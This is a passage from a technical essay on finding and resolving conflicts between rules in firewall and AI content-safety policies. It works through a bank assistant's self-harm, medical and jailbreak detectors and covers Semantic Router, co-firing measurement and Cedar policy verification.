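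The sets are too large to list packet by packet, so FIREMAN stores them as binary decision diagrams, which represent a set compactly as a series of yes-or-no tests on the header bits. It checked an 800-rule list in under three seconds. A header has a limited number of possible values, so the tool can cover all of them. Yuan and colleagues prove that it finds every misconfiguration of the kinds they define and reports no others. This guarantee doesn't extend to what the administrator intended, so the tool still has to issue warnings.

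Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni (2012), in *Detecting and Resolving Firewall Policy Anomalies*, object that FIREMAN compares each rule only with those above it and doesn't identify all the rules involved in a conflict. Their own tool divides the packets into segments that don't overlap, so that all packets in a segment match exactly the same rules. It displays the result as a grid. For the bank's three rules, the grid would look like this:

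| Segment | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings bonds, logged in | Refuse | | Allow | Refuse |
| Savings bonds, not logged in | | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Other investments, logged in | Refuse | | | Refuse |
| Other investments, not logged in | | Refuse | | Refuse |

An employee can see at once that rule 3 loses in both segments where it applies, and which rule beats it in each.

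To help resolve the conflicts, the tool then gives each conflicting segment a desired action, based on a score from 0 to 10 for the security risk of the machines involved. In the team's tests, the desired action was deny for scores above 8 and allow for scores below 2. For scores in between, the administrator picks a convention, such as giving priority to the newest rule, the most specific rule, or the rule whose author has the most authority. The tool then looks for an order of the rules that produces the desired actions. For the bank, moving rule 3 to the top would be enough.

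Sometimes no order of the rules gives the bank every result it wants. Suppose it wants the crisis-line rule to override the rule against investment advice, the investment rule to override the rule that sends complaints to a human, and the complaints rule to override the crisis-line rule. Any order violates at least one of these preferences, so the bank would have to write a separate rule for one of the overlaps. Finding the best order is also slow when many rules conflict. One firewall that Hu and colleagues studied had a group of 18 conflicting rules, which can be arranged in about 6.4 quadrillion ways, so for large groups the tool uses an order that is good but not necessarily the best.

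On real policies, mostly from university networks, the existing rule order already produced the desired action in an average of 63 percent of conflicts, and reordering raised this to 92 percent. The 37 percent of conflicts where the original order didn't produce the desired action weren't necessarily mistakes, because the desired actions came from the tool's risk scores and the chosen conventions, and the administrators who wrote the rules may have had other aims.

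Another approach is to rewrite the list automatically. *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (Cuppens, Cuppens-Boulahia and García-Alfaro, 2019) presents algorithms that point out useless rules and turn a faulty rule set into an error-free one that makes the same decision on every packet. For the bank this could be the wrong repair. The shadowed crisis-line rule never affects a decision, so the rewriting would delete it and customers in danger would still get a refusal. Someone who knows why the rule exists has to review the change.

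### Decision diagrams

Administrators can also avoid contradictions by designing the policy as a firewall decision diagram. Each point in the diagram tests one field of the packet. Its branches never overlap, and together they cover every possible value of that field. Every packet therefore follows exactly one path, and each path ends in one action, so no packet gets conflicting actions or is left without one. A program then converts the diagram into an ordinary rule list and removes redundant rules.

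The first question in a small diagram for the bank might be whether the customer speaks of their own self-harm. If so, the customer gets the crisis-line reply. If not, the next question is whether the message requests investment advice. If it does, the assistant refuses, and otherwise it answers. Anyone reading the diagram can see that the customer with the lost savings gets the crisis line. The designer can still choose the wrong action for a path, but can't accidentally let the order of the rules determine it.

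If the bank had 30 yes-or-no detectors, a diagram that tested all of them on every path could have more than a billion endings. A diagram that stops at the first yes has only 31 endings, but it is equivalent to an ordered list of 30 rules and a default, so its author has to think about order again. A practical design would probably test a few important combinations and put the remaining detectors in an ordered list.

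A company that already has a rule list can build an equivalent diagram from it. *Specification Based Firewall Testing* (Ma, 2004) does this and uses the diagram to answer queries about the firewall. With 5,000 rules, a query takes less than four seconds. The bank could use a similar method to find which messages about self-harm lead to a refusal.

Better design methods don't seem to have displaced hand-written rules. *Industrial Grade Methodology for Firewall Simulation and Requirements Verification* (2020) reports that the high-level languages researchers have developed for firewalls don't prevent every misconfiguration, and that companies rarely use them. A plausible reason for the low use, given by Al-Shaer and colleagues, is that rewriting a company's existing policy in a new language takes far more effort than checking its current rules.

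### Tests on administrators' own rules

Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write firewall rules from a description of the security requirements. One exercise involved a single firewall and took about 40 rules on average, while the other involved three firewalls and about 90 rules. The table shows the anomalies the program found, as a share of all rules.

| Experience | One firewall | Three firewalls |
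|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

For an expert, that is about 3 anomalies in 40 rules with one firewall and 16 in 90 with three. Redundant and spurious rules were common at every level of experience. The percentages are uncertain because there were so few participants, and some anomalies may have been deliberate exceptions. Still, the share of anomalies roughly doubled for experts and intermediates when they had to coordinate three firewalls, even though each of the three needed fewer rules than the single firewall. A bank that gives its input filter, tool gateway and output filter to different teams should probably expect most of its problems to come from how the rules in one interact with those in another.

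Yuan and colleagues ran FIREMAN on three real configurations with 379 rules in total. It found no shadowed rules but issued 16 warnings, eight for correlation and eight for generalization, all in one list of 141 rules. The warnings came from nine rules that allowed diagnostic messages to four particular machines, blocked some of these messages for the surrounding networks, and accepted the rest. The administrator probably intended this. If the bank's policy had many exceptions, it would get many such warnings, and employees might start to ignore them.

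FIREMAN also found seven redundancies or similar inefficiencies. Pairwise checks can miss many such problems. Across the policies they tested, Hu and colleagues identified an average of 3.8 percent of rules as redundant with a pairwise method and 6.5 percent with the segment-based method.

The most serious problems FIREMAN found were eight violations of security policy. In one firewall, the administrator had written in a comment that they wanted to block all addresses that no legitimate sender could have, but the rules blocked only three groups of them. The rules didn't contradict each other, so a check for conflicts would have missed the problem. FIREMAN caught it by also comparing the traffic the firewall accepted with a separate list of traffic that should never be accepted.

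### Do longer lists contain more errors?

In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2004) looked for violations of common security guidelines rather than conflicts between rules. The study covered 37 rule sets for Check Point's FireWall-1, collected in 2000 and 2001 from organisations including banks, hospitals and telephone companies. Wool checked for 12 types of error, such as letting outsiders manage the firewall, and found nine of them in more than half of the rule sets. Almost 80 percent of the firewalls had a rule that let any kind of service in from outside, and only one firewall had just a single error.

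To test whether complicated rule sets had more errors, Wool defined complexity as

*RC* = rules + objects + *i*(*i* − 1)/2.

Objects are the named machines and groups of machines that the rules refer to, and *i* is the number of interfaces, which are the firewall's connections to different networks. The last term counts the pairs of networks between which traffic can flow. The number of error types in a rule set was roughly

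errors ≈ ln(*RC*) + 1.5.

A firewall with 144 rules, 968 objects and 4 interfaces, close to the average in the study, has a complexity of 1,118 and a predicted 8.5 errors out of 12. Predicted errors rise with the logarithm of complexity, so doubling the complexity adds only about 0.7 of an error. The only firewalls with three or fewer errors had a complexity below 100, but two others below 100 had at least six errors.

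The sample was small and not random. The organisations had paid for an outside audit, so they may have had worse firewalls than most. Wool was also a founder of a company that sells software for analysing firewalls, and so had a commercial interest in the subject.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the study with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point and 30 from Cisco. This time there were 36 types of error, none specific to one vendor. Because the two companies' products work differently, Wool also needed a new measure of complexity, *FC*. For Check Point it is the number of rules times the number of interfaces, plus the number of objects. For Cisco it is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50. The fitted formula was

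errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(*FC*) − 10.

This predicts 14 errors at a complexity of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000, so the link between complexity and errors also held for newer products and a second vendor. The sample was again not random, and neither study covers firewalls from the last twenty years.

In the 2004 study, firewalls running newer versions of Check Point's software averaged 7.2 errors and those running older versions averaged 9.6, but in the second study the version made no noticeable difference. Wool attributes the earlier gap to safer default settings in the newer versions, which removed several of the errors on the original list. The second study counted only errors in rules that people had written themselves. By the same logic, a vendor's safer defaults could help the bank but wouldn't correct the rules its own departments add.

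*Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009), a longer version of the second study, also compares the vendors. The median Cisco firewall had 6 errors and the median Check Point firewall 14. Cisco firewalls were usually simpler, but they also had about five fewer errors than Check Point firewalls of similar complexity. The most complex Cisco firewalls, of which there were only five, were as bad as the worst from Check Point. Wool suspects that Cisco's product was so awkward to use that administrators kept their configurations short.

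Wool recommends protecting a new part of a network with its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one. The formulas predict 14 errors for one firewall with a complexity of 1,000, but 6 errors for each of ten firewalls with a complexity of 100, or 60 in total. The advantage of small firewalls must therefore be that each error exposes less of the network and is easier to find. The dissertation *On the modular verification and design of firewalls* similarly proposes building a firewall from simple modules instead of one long list. If each of the bank's departments had its own short list, employees could understand their own rules more easily, but the bank would still have to decide which department's rule to follow when two lists conflict.

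### What does not carry over to detectors

*A theory for the design and analysis of firewalls*, another dissertation, describes its methods as straightforward to extend to other rule-based systems, but its examples are all systems that sort or protect network packets, whose fields have exact values. A packet's destination port either is 25 or isn't, and a program can work out from two rules alone whether one covers the other. A self-harm detector, by contrast, produces a score that can be wrong, and no one can list all the messages that would push it over its threshold.

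Shadowing shows the difference. Suppose the bank's two self-harm rules use separate detectors. The upper rule's detector looks for any mention of self-harm, and the lower rule's looks for customers who mention their own. Judging by these descriptions, the upper rule covers the lower one completely. But if each detector misses 10 percent of messages in which customers mention their own self-harm, and the misses are independent, the upper rule refuses 90 percent of these messages and the lower one sends the crisis-line reply to 9 percent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.43, as they did for two of Yang's judges, about 5 percent get the reply.

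A rule that works occasionally is harder to diagnose than one that never works. If misses are independent, an employee who tests the assistant with 20 such messages has about an 85 percent chance of seeing the crisis-line reply at least once, and could easily conclude that the rule works as intended.

Firewall methods still apply exactly to part of the bank's policy. Once the thresholds are fixed, each detector outputs yes or no, so 30 detectors have about 1.07 billion possible combinations of outputs. A tool like FIREMAN can check rules over this finite set without listing every combination. If the lower rule's condition were "the self-harm detector fires AND the user speaks of themselves", and the upper rule used the same self-harm detector, the lower rule could never take effect, whatever mistakes the detector made. The check would have to distinguish all four of the bank's actions, because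 a firewall would treat both a refusal and a crisis-line reply as "deny". It also couldn't resolve conflicts that depend on how high the scores are.

If two rules use different detectors, the bank has to measure their overlap on real messages, and a small sample can easily miss it. If the detectors never fire together on 1,000 randomly chosen messages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With a million messages a day, the two rules could contradict each other on up to 3,000 of them.

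## Conflicts between detectors that give scores

Two rules that look mutually exclusive can both apply to the same message, because a learned detector responds to whatever resembles its examples, not to the definition its author intended. For example, a detector for mathematics can easily fire on a physics question. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Semantic Router, a program that sends each message to one of several language models.

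### A physics question for the mathematics model

In one example, a company has one model for mathematics and another for science. The mathematics detector covers college mathematics and abstract algebra, and the science detector covers college physics and chemistry, so their subjects don't overlap. Both detectors have a threshold of 0.5. A user asks a quantum physics question about how likely a particle is to tunnel through a barrier. The mathematics detector scores it 0.52 and the science detector scores it 0.89, so both fire. The mathematics rule has higher priority, so the question goes to the mathematics model even though the science detector's score was much higher.

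Semantic Router can warn an author when two detectors list the same category, but these two have no category in common. It can also warn when two rules use the same type of detector without excluding each other, and it suggests changing the science rule to "science AND NOT mathematics". That edit would remove the warning without changing where any message goes, because the science rule already gets only the messages that the mathematics rule hasn't taken. Excluding science from the mathematics rule would fix the routing of the physics question, but it could send a calculus problem about chemical reactions to the science model.

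Liu and colleagues add three types of conflict to the classical firewall anomalies:

- In a probable conflict, two detectors fire together on a substantial share of real messages.
- In soft shadowing, the higher-priority rule usually wins, even when the other rule's detector is far more confident.
- In a calibration conflict, two detectors cover separate categories on paper, but both fire on messages near the boundary.

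One pair of rules can have all three problems, since a probable conflict is about how often the detectors fire together, soft shadowing is about which rule wins, and a calibration conflict is about why it happens. The physics question is a calibration conflict. If users often asked such questions, the same two rules would also have a probable conflict and soft shadowing.

### What a company can check in advance

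Some rules use exact conditions, such as whether a message contains a keyword or the user belongs to a certain group. A program can find conflicts between these rules from their definitions alone, as it can for firewall rules.

Other detectors use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the lists are treated as vectors and scaled to the same length, each text becomes a point on a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. Each detector has a reference point for its topic and fires when a message's point is close enough to it. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two points in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The points that make the detector fire form a cap on the sphere, like the area around the North Pole.

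A threshold *t* gives a cap with an angular radius of arccos *t*. Two caps overlap if the angle between their reference points is less than

arccos *t*₁ + arccos *t*₂.

With both thresholds at 0.8, each cap has a radius of 36.9 degrees, so the caps overlap if their reference points are less than 73.7 degrees apart (a cosine similarity above 0.28). With both thresholds at 0.5, they overlap at any similarity above −0.5, so only topics that are almost opposites stay separate. Raising both thresholds to 0.95 separates topics with a similarity below about 0.8, but the detectors would then miss many messages on their own subjects.

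Real detectors can have several reference points. In an example from vLLM (2026), which develops Semantic Router, a technical-support detector compares each message with "installation guide" and "troubleshooting steps" and uses the better match. The test must then compare every reference point of one detector with every reference point of the other.

Two detectors can never fire together if their caps don't overlap, but if the caps do overlap, the test doesn't measure how often both fire. Liu and colleagues claim that geometry alone can settle whether there is a probable conflict, but they define a probable conflict by its share of real messages, which can't be calculated from geometry. A large overlap might contain no message that anyone ever sends, and one of the bank's most common questions, how to use a card abroad, might fall in a tiny overlap between its detectors for cards and for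 travel.

Most safety detectors are classifiers whose firing region has no simple shape. Liu and colleagues call calibration conflicts between classifiers "undecidable" unless the distribution of inputs is known. In computer science, a problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case of it. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that it is undecidable whether an idealised transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern text classifiers, accepts at least one input. Determining whether two detectors can fire together is at least as hard, because if one of them always fires, the question is whether the other ever does.

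The problem becomes decidable if inputs have a maximum length or the network uses fixed-precision numbers, and real detectors have both limits. Solving it would still take far too long in practice. Even a solution would only show whether some message sets off both detectors. The bank needs to know how many customers send such a message, which it can only learn from its traffic.

### Making detectors compete

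For embedding detectors, Liu and colleagues propose putting related topics in a group and making them compete. If *s*ᵢ is a message's similarity to topic *i*, the detector's new score is

exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / [exp(*s*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*s*ₖ/*T*)].

This function is called softmax, and *k* is the number of detectors in the group. The new scores always add up to 1, so one detector's score can rise only if another's falls. Lowering the temperature *T* gives more of the total to the detector with the highest score.

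Suppose the physics question has similarities of 0.52 to mathematics, 0.89 to science and 0.31 to a third topic. At a temperature of 0.1, the three exponentials are about 181, 7,332 and 22, so the new scores are 0.024, 0.973 and 0.003. The paper prints 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04 for the same inputs, which no single temperature could produce. The example still works because only science passes a threshold of 0.5 in both sets of scores.

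The theorem behind the method has a more serious error. It states that at most one detector can fire if the threshold is above 1/*k* and the temperature approaches zero. The proof then extends this to any temperature through the false inference that only one score can exceed 1/*k* because the scores add up to 1. With three detectors, 1/*k* is 0.333, but at a temperature of 0.1, similarities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.55 give scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so two detectors fire at a threshold of 0.4.

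If the threshold is at least one half, at most one topic can pass it, because two scores above one half would add up to more than 1. Sometimes no topic passes. For example, a message that is equally similar to all three topics scores one third on each.

Softmax also discards how well the message matched any topic. Suppose a user asks where to have lunch, and the similarities are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. The first detector's new score is 0.72, so it fires on a message almost unrelated to its topic.

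The released software avoids both problems. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Partitions*, the router first compares each detector's score with that detector's own threshold, then keeps the most confident detector that fired, or falls back on a default topic if none did. Softmax only rescales the scores there and doesn't change which detector is chosen. Picking the highest score guarantees a single winner, so the error in the theorem shouldn't affect users.

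### Whether there should be one winner

Choosing a single winning detector suits a router, since usually only one model answers. The vLLM Semantic Router documentation advises against this when the detectors cover unrelated concepts or when later rules need results from several of them. Both conditions often hold for safety detectors, because a message can be both a medical question and a sign of self-harm.

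Developers of safety classifiers usually allow for a message to involve several harms. The GLiGuard model from Zaratiana and colleagues uses softmax to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", but scores its 14 harm categories independently. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes another classifier with 14 independent scores. In its training data, harmful messages were often labelled with one category and the others were left blank. The team didn't treat the blanks as evidence that other harms were absent, because some harms, such as fraud and illegal activity, often occur together. For each harmful message, it marked at most one clearly unrelated category as absent.

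Picking the highest score would also be a poor way to choose between safety rules, because scores from two detectors are comparable only if both are calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) explains that a calibrated model is more likely to be right when its confidence is higher. For example, about 80 percent of the messages that a calibrated self-harm detector scores at 0.8 concern self-harm. Ovalle and colleagues found that the scores of language models prompted for a verdict tend to cluster near 0 or 1. If the bank used such a model to detect requests for investment advice and a trained classifier to detect self-harm, the model might output 0.99 where the classifier outputs 0.7, only because they produce scores differently.

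Even perfectly calibrated scores measure how likely something is but not how much it matters. For example, a 60 percent chance that a customer is suicidal should count for more than a 95 percent chance that they want a share tip.

Two safety detectors can often both be correct when they fire together, and the conflict is between the actions they trigger. Detectors that trigger the same refusal can fire together without a problem. If 25 of the bank's 30 detectors trigger one standard refusal and the other five each have their own action, 300 of the 435 pairs can't conflict. The bank's developers have to examine the other 135.

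### A crisis reply against a refusal of medical advice

Suppose the bank's assistant refuses to give medical advice. A customer who has fallen behind on a loan asks how many sleeping tablets they can take at once, and adds that they want everything to stop. The medical detector scores the message 0.93, the self-harm detector scores it 0.71, and both fire.

| Policy | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
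| Medical rule first | A refusal to give medical advice |
| Softmax over both detectors | The same refusal |
| Crisis rule first | The standard crisis reply |
| Separate rule for the overlap | A crisis reply written for this situation |

Softmax at a temperature of 0.1 reduces the self-harm score to 0.10, so a rule based on the new scores can't detect that the customer may be in danger. Putting the crisis rule first is much better, but the standard crisis reply was probably written for someone who needs to talk, and might not include instructions for a customer who has already taken the tablets.

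The rule for the overlap has the condition "self-harm AND medical advice" and takes priority over the other two. Its reply can withhold the dose, give the crisis line, and tell the customer to call an ambulance if they have taken anything, and the rule can also alert a trained employee. Withholding a dose and offering a crisis line conflicted only because the system could send just one prepared reply. Liu and colleagues sketch a similar solution for the physics question, in which a message that sets off both detectors goes to a third model for physics.

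The overlap rule applies only when both detectors fire. If each catches 90 percent of such messages and their misses are independent, 81 percent of these customers get the special reply, 9 percent get the standard crisis reply, 9 percent get the medical refusal, and 1 percent get none of these. The order of the other two rules no longer matters, because any message that sets off both detectors goes to the overlap rule. The 9 percent who get the medical refusal are the most worrying, and reordering the rules can't help them because the self-harm detector never fired.

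A general convention for resolving conflicts may not settle this case. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a system for supervising AI agents, applies the most restrictive action when its safeguards disagree. From most to least restrictive, its actions are blocking, asking the user to confirm, giving the agent feedback, and allowing. The medical refusal and the crisis reply both block the model's own answer, so this order doesn't determine which one to send. A rule that every prohibition overrides every permission doesn't determine it either.

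Liu and colleagues also describe tiers, which combine priority with confidence. The router considers higher tiers first and uses confidence to choose within a tier. The bank could put its crisis rules in the top tier and ordinary topics, such as mortgages and savings, in a lower one, where the router would choose between them by confidence.

### A real rule set with the same conflict

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for mental-health chatbots built with two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology. A language model answers factual questions about the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. The trainees treat a question about medication quantities as a crisis signal even without other signs of risk. That rule would protect the 9 percent of customers whom the bank's self-harm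 detector missed.

Two of the filter's four checks can conflict. The crisis check returns "block with resources" if the message contains a crisis signal and the draft doesn't include 988 or 911, the US numbers for the crisis line and emergency services. The medication check returns "block" if the draft names a medication and gives a dose or instructions for taking it. If both fire, the filter uses the crisis check's outcome.

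This order can leave a person with less help when the draft is better. Suppose a person in crisis asks about tablets and the draft gives a dose without a crisis number. Both checks fire, and the person gets the block message with crisis resources. If the draft gives the same dose but also includes 988, only the medication check fires. The plain block message then replaces the whole draft, including the number.

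The two replacement messages still had placeholder wording, so the team could solve this by putting 988 in both. It could also add a rule to block with resources whenever the message contains a crisis signal and the medication check fires, regardless of what the draft included. The team had a program check all 393,216 valid combinations of facts for properties such as whether each combination leads to exactly one outcome, but the program didn't check whether everyone in crisis gets a crisis line number.

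Giving the crisis check priority also lets its false alarms override the other detectors. Against the trainees' labels, it fired wrongly in 39 of 81 cases, compared with 23 of 81 for a language model that judged the same conversations against the written rules. Each missed 2 of 13 real violations. False alarms are harmful here because Lyu and colleagues' filter replaces the whole answer instead of adding a crisis line to it. In a test on 500 borderline but mostly harmless health prompts, the share of blocked replies rose from 6 to 16 percent after the team revised the rules and its questions to the model. The share rose mainly because the model more often failed to determine whether the user was in acute distress, and the filter treats an undetermined answer as a crisis.

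The language-model judge had a different weakness, which was that it called for a crisis number in 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one. When the team asked the same model only whether a recognised crisis resource was present, it answered yes for 54 of those 55. This supports asking a model small factual questions and writing the overlap as an explicit rule, although the filter also benefited from finding the numbers by exact text matching.

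### Counting co-firing in logged traffic

Outside researchers sometimes can't tell whether a detector missed a message or another rule overrode it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's health assistant with the case of a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none of 16 when it also included normal test results. The test results may have lowered a self-harm detector's score, or they may have triggered something else that overrode the detector. The fix would be a better detector in the first case and a different order of precedence in the second. OpenAI could probably tell from its logs which happened, but the researchers couldn't.

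To measure co-firing, the bank needs the raw scores of all its detectors on the same messages, including the detectors whose rules lost. Routers don't always produce all of these scores. For example, the router in *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves computing power by running only the types of detector that its active rules use. If detectors compete in a group, the bank also has to record their scores before the competition, or they will never appear in the log as firing together.

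Some products make these conflicts easier to handle. The June 2026 release of vLLM's Semantic Router records which detectors fired and which rule applied. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode that reports what a safeguard finds without acting on it. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a separate interface that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and leaves the action to the customer.

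Each of the bank's detectors fires on about 5,000 of a million messages a day. If two detectors were independent, they would fire together on about 25. Suppose the log has 400 messages on which both the self-harm and medical detectors fired. That is 16 times the number expected by chance, so the two must be responding to something related. Those 400 are also 8 percent of the messages that set off the medical detector, so the medical rule loses that share of its cases when the crisis rule comes first. If the overlap were 4,500 messages, the medical rule would lose 90 percent of its cases and would be nearly shadowed.

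The bank can count these overlaps without labeling messages, so it can use large samples. It needs about 96 overlaps to estimate a rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence. At 400 overlaps per million messages, that takes 240,000 messages, or about six hours of traffic. At 25 per million, it takes 3.8 million messages, or nearly four days. Employees then need to read only a sample of the overlapping messages to decide what each customer should have received. If the bank stores each detector's score, and not just whether it fired, it can also calculate how a new threshold would change the overlaps.

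These rates can change when a vendor updates a detector or customers start asking about something new. Liu and colleagues suggest continuously monitoring co-firing in live traffic, but leave this for future work. They show through examples that such conflicts can happen, but give no measured rates.

### Test messages with expected outcomes

Semantic Router's rule language also has test blocks, in which the rule writer lists messages and the rule that should handle each. In one example from Liu and colleagues' paper, a question about the probability of quantum tunnelling should go to the science model. If the software runs this message through the real detectors and the mathematics rule wins, the test fails, and the rule writer learns about the conflict before any user does.

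The paper is inconsistent about whether the software runs the test messages through the live detectors. It does in the description of the design, but the description of the implementation mentions only checks that each named rule exists and that no test message is empty. The physics question would pass both checks. A company that relies on test blocks should include a test that ought to fail and confirm that it does.

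A useful test set for the bank would include messages that should set off only the self-harm detector, only the medical detector, and both. Each message needs several versions, because passing a test shows only that the policy handles that exact wording. The ChatGPT Health result suggests adding details that shouldn't matter, such as a paragraph about the customer's account, to see whether the crisis reply still appears. The log of messages that set off more than one detector can supply more tests, once employees have decided on the right response to each and removed personal data. The bank should rerun the whole set whenever a detector or threshold changes, even if the rules stay the same.

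## What can be proved about a policy

A test shows how a policy handles the messages it includes. For some policies, a program can also prove a statement about every possible request. The methods come from access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what in a system. Access-control rules normally use exact facts, such as a user's identity or the amount of a payment, which a program can reason about completely.

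### How access-control systems settle disagreements

A request in access control consists of a principal (the person or program asking), an action and a resource, such as a customer, a transfer and an account. Each rule permits or denies the requests that meet its condition. When rules disagree, the system needs a precedence convention, which XACML, a standard language for access policies, calls a combining algorithm. Three of XACML's algorithms are:

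- **Deny-overrides:** any deny rule that applies blocks the request.
- **Permit-overrides:** any permit rule that applies lets the request through.
- **First-applicable:** the first rule in the list that applies determines the outcome.

Suppose a bank's agent has one rule permitting transfers between a customer's own accounts and another denying transfers above $10,000. A customer asks to move $20,000 into their own savings account. Deny-overrides blocks the transfer, permit-overrides allows it, and first-applicable follows whichever rule is listed first.

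Deny-overrides protects a prohibition from permissions that other people add later. But making an exception requires editing the prohibition itself, because an added permit can't override it. Permit-overrides makes exceptions easy, but one carelessly written permit can allow something that several departments meant to block. First-applicable lets authors write exceptions in either direction, but it has all the ordering problems of a firewall list.

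### Cedar's three choices

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source policy language that Amazon Web Services uses in its own products. The language has only permit and forbid rules, and it fixes the conventions instead of letting each policy author choose them.

Cedar denies any request that no permit policy covers, so it blocks cases that everyone forgot. This is safe but can stop legitimate work. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* warns that a system with no policies denies everything.

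In Cedar, any forbid rule that applies overrides every permit rule. In the Cedar paper's example, a to-do list application has one rule that lets all users create lists and another that forbids interns from doing so. An intern's request to create a list matches both, and Cedar denies it. If a bank's compliance department forbids refunds above $2,500, no other department can allow a $3,000 refund by adding a permit rule. The drawback, as with deny-overrides, is that the compliance department has to write any exception into its own rule.

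The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, so departments can add rules without agreeing on where they go. But rule writers also can't use position to make one forbid outrank another. This matters when forbids have different results, as in the bank's assistant, which has to choose between a refusal and a crisis reply.

Cedar also has no general loops, and its rules can't change data, so every check finishes and the same request always gets the same answer from the same data. These restrictions probably help its speed too. On three example applications, Cutler and colleagues found Cedar about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, two rival languages.

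A policy can still contain dead rules when the order of its rules doesn't matter. A permit has no effect if a forbid covers every request it would allow, and someone has to check for this.

### From a rule to a proof

Suppose the only rule in a photo-sharing application permits users to view or comment on a photo if they own it. The developer wants to know whether anyone else could ever view the photo. The analysis has four steps:

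1. A compiler turns the rules into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Here the formula is "the action is view or comment, AND the user is the owner".
2. The program adds the opposite of what the developer hopes to prove, "the action is view, AND the user is not the owner".
3. A program called an SMT solver looks for values that make the combined formula true. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, which means that the solver can handle numbers, text and sets as well as true and false.
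4. If the solver finds such values, they form a counterexample, a specific request that breaks the developer's expectation. If it establishes that there are none, the expectation holds for every possible request.

In this case the formula requires the user both to be and not to be the owner, so no request can satisfy it. The solver deduces this instead of trying users one at a time, so the proof covers users who haven't signed up yet. Translating and solving such questions took an average of 75 milliseconds on the example applications' policies.

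A mistake in the compiler could make the solver prove something about the wrong policy. Cedar's developers therefore wrote the compiler in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved it sound and complete. Soundness means that if the analysis reports that an expectation holds, it holds for every request. Completeness means that if the analysis reports a violation, a request that causes it exists. Unlike most detectors, the analysis is guaranteed to have no misses or false alarms.

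The guarantee is weaker for the engine that makes Cedar's decisions in production, which is a separate program written in Rust. The developers compared it with the Lean version on many random inputs but didn't prove that the two always agree.

The method works on a very large scale. Amazon's Zelkova, a tool older than Cedar, translates AWS customers' access policies into formulas and can check, for example, whether a policy would make stored files public. In *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022), Neha Rungta of Amazon reports that Zelkova went from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion in five years. That growth shows the method is fast and efficient enough for routine use, though it doesn't measure how many harmful mistakes Zelkova has prevented.

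### Four findings and a faulty rewrite

In 2025, AWS released tools that apply this method to Cedar policies. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists four problems the tools can find within one policy set. The examples in the table are for a bank's agent.

| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowed permit | Another permit already allows everything this one does | "Permit refunds up to $100" next to "permit refunds up to $500" |
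| Impossible condition | No request can meet the permit's condition | "Permit refunds that are above $500 and below $100" |
| Forbid override | A forbid blocks everything the permit would allow | "Permit refunds above $3,000" next to "forbid refunds above $2,500" |
| Complete denial | The policies deny every request of some type | No customer can ever file a dispute |

Cedar's terms differ from those in firewall research. Firewall researchers call Cedar's shadowed permit a redundant rule, and they call its forbid override shadowing. Someone using both kinds of tool could easily mistake a dead rule for a harmless duplicate.

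None of the four checks requires the author to state what the policy is for, so they can't detect a policy that is consistent but wrong. One example is the firewall in Yuan and colleagues' study, which blocked only some of the forged addresses its administrator wanted to block. To find such a mistake, someone has to write down a property and check it with the solver, or compare the policy with one known to be right.

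AWS gives an example of such a comparison. A photo-sharing application has one long rule. It lets users view and comment on a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file that isn't private. To make this easier to read, a developer splits it into three rules:

- Permit owners to view and comment on their photos.
- Permit everyone to view and comment on PNG and JPEG files.
- Forbid viewing and commenting on private files.

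The tool reports that the new version is less permissive for both actions, even though it looks equivalent. The forbid overrides every permit, including the one for owners, so people can no longer see their own private photos. The developer can fix this by deleting the forbid and adding "unless the file is private" to the second permit. The tool then proves that the corrected version allows exactly the same requests as the old one.

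This mistake would be easy to miss in testing. A developer might check that strangers can't open private photos and that owners can open public ones, and both tests would pass. The mistake also shows a drawback of letting every forbid win, because the natural way to write "private files are off limits" blocks the owner too.

### Proving something about the bank's assistant

The same method applies to rules that use detectors, because a solver can treat the result of each of the bank's 30 detectors as an unknown true-or-false value.

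Suppose the bank wants to prove that a self-harm flag never ends in a bare refusal, meaning a refusal without a crisis line. The crisis rule comes above the ordinary refusals in the bank's list. But the security team has put its own rule at the very top, which refuses any message that sets off the jailbreak detector. Let *s* be true if the self-harm detector fires, *j* if the jailbreak detector fires, and *D* if any detector with an ordinary refusal fires. The customer gets a bare refusal when

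*R* = *j* OR (NOT *s* AND *D*).

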